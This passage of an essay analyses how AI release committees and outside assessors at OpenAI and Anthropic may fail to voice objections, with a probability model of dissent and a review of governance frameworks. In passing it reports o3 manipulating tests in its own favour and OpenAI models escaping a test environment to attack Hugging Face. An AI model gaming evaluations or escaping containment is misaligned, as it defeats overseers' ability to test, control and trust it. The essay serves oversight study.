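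On paper, the burden of proof falls on the people who want to release the model, whereas Challenger's engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe. SAG has to give reasons for its recommendations, and it can recommend release only if it is confident that the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, also commits the company to writing down why the remaining risks are acceptable and what could undermine that justification.

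Other rules make it harder to hold up a release. SAG must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Its silence doesn't count as approval, but OpenAI's leadership can decide without waiting for SAG, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A member who wants another month of testing can get it only if the chief executive agrees or the board steps in.

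Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most dangerous levels the framework describes.

### How Anthropic checks its own judgement

According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the original 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and clarified in April that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it (Anthropic, 2026).

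Objecting to a release could be easier when a rule requires a pause once a model crosses a threshold, because the objector only has to show that the model has crossed it. If the pause is optional, she has to persuade her colleagues to choose one, which probably means a longer argument and more ill will.

It has also become harder to show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a level of research ability that would require a fuller safety argument, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the relevant tests that they were no longer informative. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic instead relied mainly on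 a survey of 16 of its own staff.

Even if they answered separately, 16 colleagues who use the same model for similar work may share blind spots, as Kohli's nine language models did. They may also all prefer the answer that causes their employer less trouble.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that elects some of the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The trust also approves the company's choice of reviewers.

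### What the court studies predict

If release committees behave like courts, we can infer that they approve models almost unanimously, because their members are few, work together constantly and have colleagues who want the product released. They are also busy. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing models "more often than ever". The evidence from courts is stronger for the effects of close contact and workload than for the effect of a small group.

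Some objections should also lead to changes to the release conditions instead of a recorded dissent, much as majorities in Fischman's model sometimes gave way to a determined colleague. A release committee has more room to compromise than an asylum panel because it can add a safeguard or limit who gets access.

OpenAI's model Astra is an example of approval with changed conditions. In August 2026, the company thought Astra might have reached "Critical", the higher of the framework's two danger levels, for cyberattacks. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI should stop developing a model at that level until it has specified good enough safeguards. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and described the stronger safeguards planned for the model's release. We don't know whether anyone on SAG wanted a longer halt.

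METR's review of Anthropic's risk report also led to changes, and outsiders can see some of the process. METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one and explained the differences. The update accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report. Courts rarely leave such a clear record of how a judge's objection changed a colleague's draft.

Neither case is good evidence that people held back. SAG's list of options doesn't include refusing outright to release a model with inadequate safeguards, so its objections would usually lead to new conditions even if its members spoke freely. Unanimous approval could also mean that most releases are easy to judge. OpenAI expects most releases to need few safeguards beyond those it already has.

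### More members or more candour

Suppose a new model has a serious fault and each of three committee members has a 50% chance of noticing it. If everyone who notices speaks up, the chance that at least one member objects is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). If each member who notices speaks up only a quarter of the time, each has a 12.5% chance of objecting (0.5 × 0.25), and the chance that at least one objects falls to 33% (1 − 0.875³).

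The company could double the committee to six members, which would raise the chance of an objection to 55%, or double the members' willingness to speak up, which would raise it to 58%. The two remedies are about equally effective if members notice faults independently and decide independently whether to speak, as these figures assume. The table shows the results when one or the other assumption is dropped.

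| | Three members, each speaks up 25% of the time | Six members, 25% | Three members, 50% | Three members, always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members notice and speak up independently | 33% | 55% | 58% | 87.5% |
| All notice the fault or none do | 29% | 41% | 44% | 50% |
| All feel free to speak or none do | 22% | 25% | 44% | 87.5% |

Members might all miss a fault because they have read the same staff report. If this happens half the time, adding members cannot raise the chance of an objection above 50%, because in those cases nobody has noticed the fault. To raise it further, the company would need to give members different evidence.

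Committee members might also all keep quiet for the same reason, for example because the chief executive has announced a launch date. Three more members then add only three percentage points, since the announcement silences them too. Making members more willing to speak up helps much more. A committee of employees seems closest to this case, though nobody has measured how strongly their silences are correlated.

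A committee whose members are reluctant to object would be hard to identify from its record. Suppose a three-member committee reviews 20 models in a year, four of them with a serious fault, and never objects to a sound one. If its members act independently and speak up a quarter of the time, the committee should object to one or two models, and about 93% of its decisions will be unanimous. If they always speak up, it should object to three or four, and about 82% will be unanimous. A difference of two objections in a year could easily be due to chance.

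An objection also has to persuade the person who decides. If the chief executive acted on half of the objections, the reluctant committee would stop only about one faulty model in six.

### Too little time, and a disputed reorganisation

A committee can also miss a fault because the people who test models for it have too little time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than the earlier o1. METR thought the models would probably have scored higher if it had put more effort into testing them. It also found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour.

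OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety. A few months later it told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release. Early versions help testers prepare, but it is unclear from this answer whether they had enough time with the final version.

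Haste reduces objections even if everyone is frank. If haste cut each member's chance of noticing the fault in the example from 50% to 30%, the chance that anyone objects would fall from 33% to 21%, with no change in members' willingness to speak up.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. The delay had allowed better testing, and the company judged that it posed minimal risk. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This gives testers more time, but a model's abilities can also grow for longer between tests.

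The reports that reach a committee also depend on how the company organises its safety staff. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks. The reported disbanding came a few weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the company denied disbanding the team and said that strong research leaders covered each area of risk and all reported to its head of safety.

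In both accounts, different senior staff now handle different dangers. This may bring more expertise to each danger. But the staff could miss a risk that combines two dangers, and SAG would then have to notice it by comparing the staff's reports.

#### Release may be too late

Some harm happens before a release committee has a model to approve. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their overseers, argues that such tests couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

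In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs for their most advanced models. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, full arguments backed by evidence, like those in aviation and nuclear power. Continuing to train a model would then require written work, as releasing one already does. So far these are early guidelines, and OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration.

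### Employees instead of judges

OpenAI's leadership appoints SAG's members for one year at a time and decides whether to reappoint them, so they lack a federal judge's job security. A member who opposes a release may need the same leaders to reappoint her later that year. She probably also depends on them for her main job.

OpenAI gives another reason for short terms. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes a spokesperson who said the one-year terms were meant to balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". Rotation could make dissent easier in one way, because members who serve together for only a year have less time to build the loyalties that seem to restrain long-serving judges. Rotation would help more if someone other than the company's leadership chose the replacements.

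Many employees of AI companies also have a financial interest in the decision. Suppose a member owns $1 million of her company's shares and expects a delay to lower their value by 2%. She loses $20,000 if she persuades the company to wait. If she objects and fails, her shares keep their value, but she has annoyed her colleagues. A secret ballot wouldn't remove the financial incentive to approve the release, just as it wouldn't for FDA advisers who own shares.

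OpenAI's directors are supposed to ignore this kind of interest. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure, it agreed that its directors would consider only its mission when making safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors these agreements, considers this the most important concession because it prevents directors from weighing stockholders' profits. On paper, this makes the board a better check than SAG. But the board can't respond to a serious disagreement unless it learns of it, and SAG's rules don't require anyone to record a member's dissent.

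Competition adds another pressure that judges don't face. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its own. It may do so only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Even with these limits, the provision gives colleagues who favour a release an argument that the objector has to answer.

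An employee who thinks OpenAI is breaking or misapplying its framework can use the company's procedure for raising concerns. The procedure is less useful if the company has followed every step but she thinks the evidence is too weak. The framework has no equivalent of NASA's Formal Dissent, which an engineer can appeal one level at a time.

### Giving the objection to outsiders

A company can ask outsiders to look for faults and write the objections. Outsiders don't depend on its managers for promotion, and some take no money from it. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access to their models.

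In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The table compares three of these arrangements.

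| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six METR staff | Six weeks with selected models, tests and records | Four months with an agreed scope, for six Apollo staff |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | Transluce controls its own report | Apollo publishes reports and can explain the limits on its work |
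| What the company can keep out | Narrow redactions | Non-public information, and any result about a model used only inside OpenAI | Confidential information |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors reveal them. The delay is sensible if criminals could learn from a report how to misuse a model. But a finding published after a launch can't help the public judge whether the launch was wise, so a delay is easier to justify if the company also waits to release the model.

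The ban on publishing results about internal models could keep more from the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will examine at least one internal model but can publish only what they find in released ones. If the worst fault is in the internal model, the public report will have to leave it out. But the full, unredacted findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, so managers can't keep them from the directors.

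Transluce can also ask for more access as it goes along. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. This makes it harder for OpenAI to refuse, because it would have to explain a refusal to the public.

Apollo Research has a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it said it would look for signs that models try to undermine human control during training, testing and use inside OpenAI. By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the project, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Other researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. If Apollo had no right to disclose such limits, readers could mistake an inconclusive report for a reassuring one.

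#### Employee-level access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. He hoped the pilot would lead to something stronger. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

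That plan also gives Transluce something to lose. The two organisations haven't settled the details, and OpenAI approves which Transluce staff can take part in the pilot. An assessor who writes a harsh report may worry about not being invited back. Transluce doesn't depend on OpenAI for payment, so the pressure should be weaker than for an employee, but this is an inference and the pilot has only just begun.

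Assessors don't risk losing access when they can get a model without the company's help. METR, for example, has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. Assessors can't do this when a model exists only on the developer's own computers.

None of these agreements gives an outsider a vote on a release. Under them, outsiders rather than employees write the objections, but the chief executive can still release the model.

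#### The White House deadlines

The US government is pushing companies towards outside review. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The deadlines come from the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September. OpenAI says its embedded assessors help it meet those commitments, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible.

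Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors a month before they know what the standards require. An auditor could still ask useful questions, such as how often the chief executive overrules the safety team and whether anyone records it.

#### Legal protection for employees

Outside reviewers see only part of what employees see, so employees still need to be able to speak up. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation, and in early 2026 it gave staff more ways to raise concerns that it is breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy, including the option to inquire informally before making a report. An earlier version of the Responsible Scaling Policy already promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously.

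California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly protects employees who raise concerns about whether a developer is following its safety framework, according to the website TensorFeed. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law.

This should help an employee who discovers that her company skipped a required test. It probably does less for a SAG member who thinks the company ran every test and still drew the wrong conclusion, because she may have no breach to report. The company could also discourage her without firing her, by appointing someone else after her year of service, and she would find it hard to prove that her objection was the reason.
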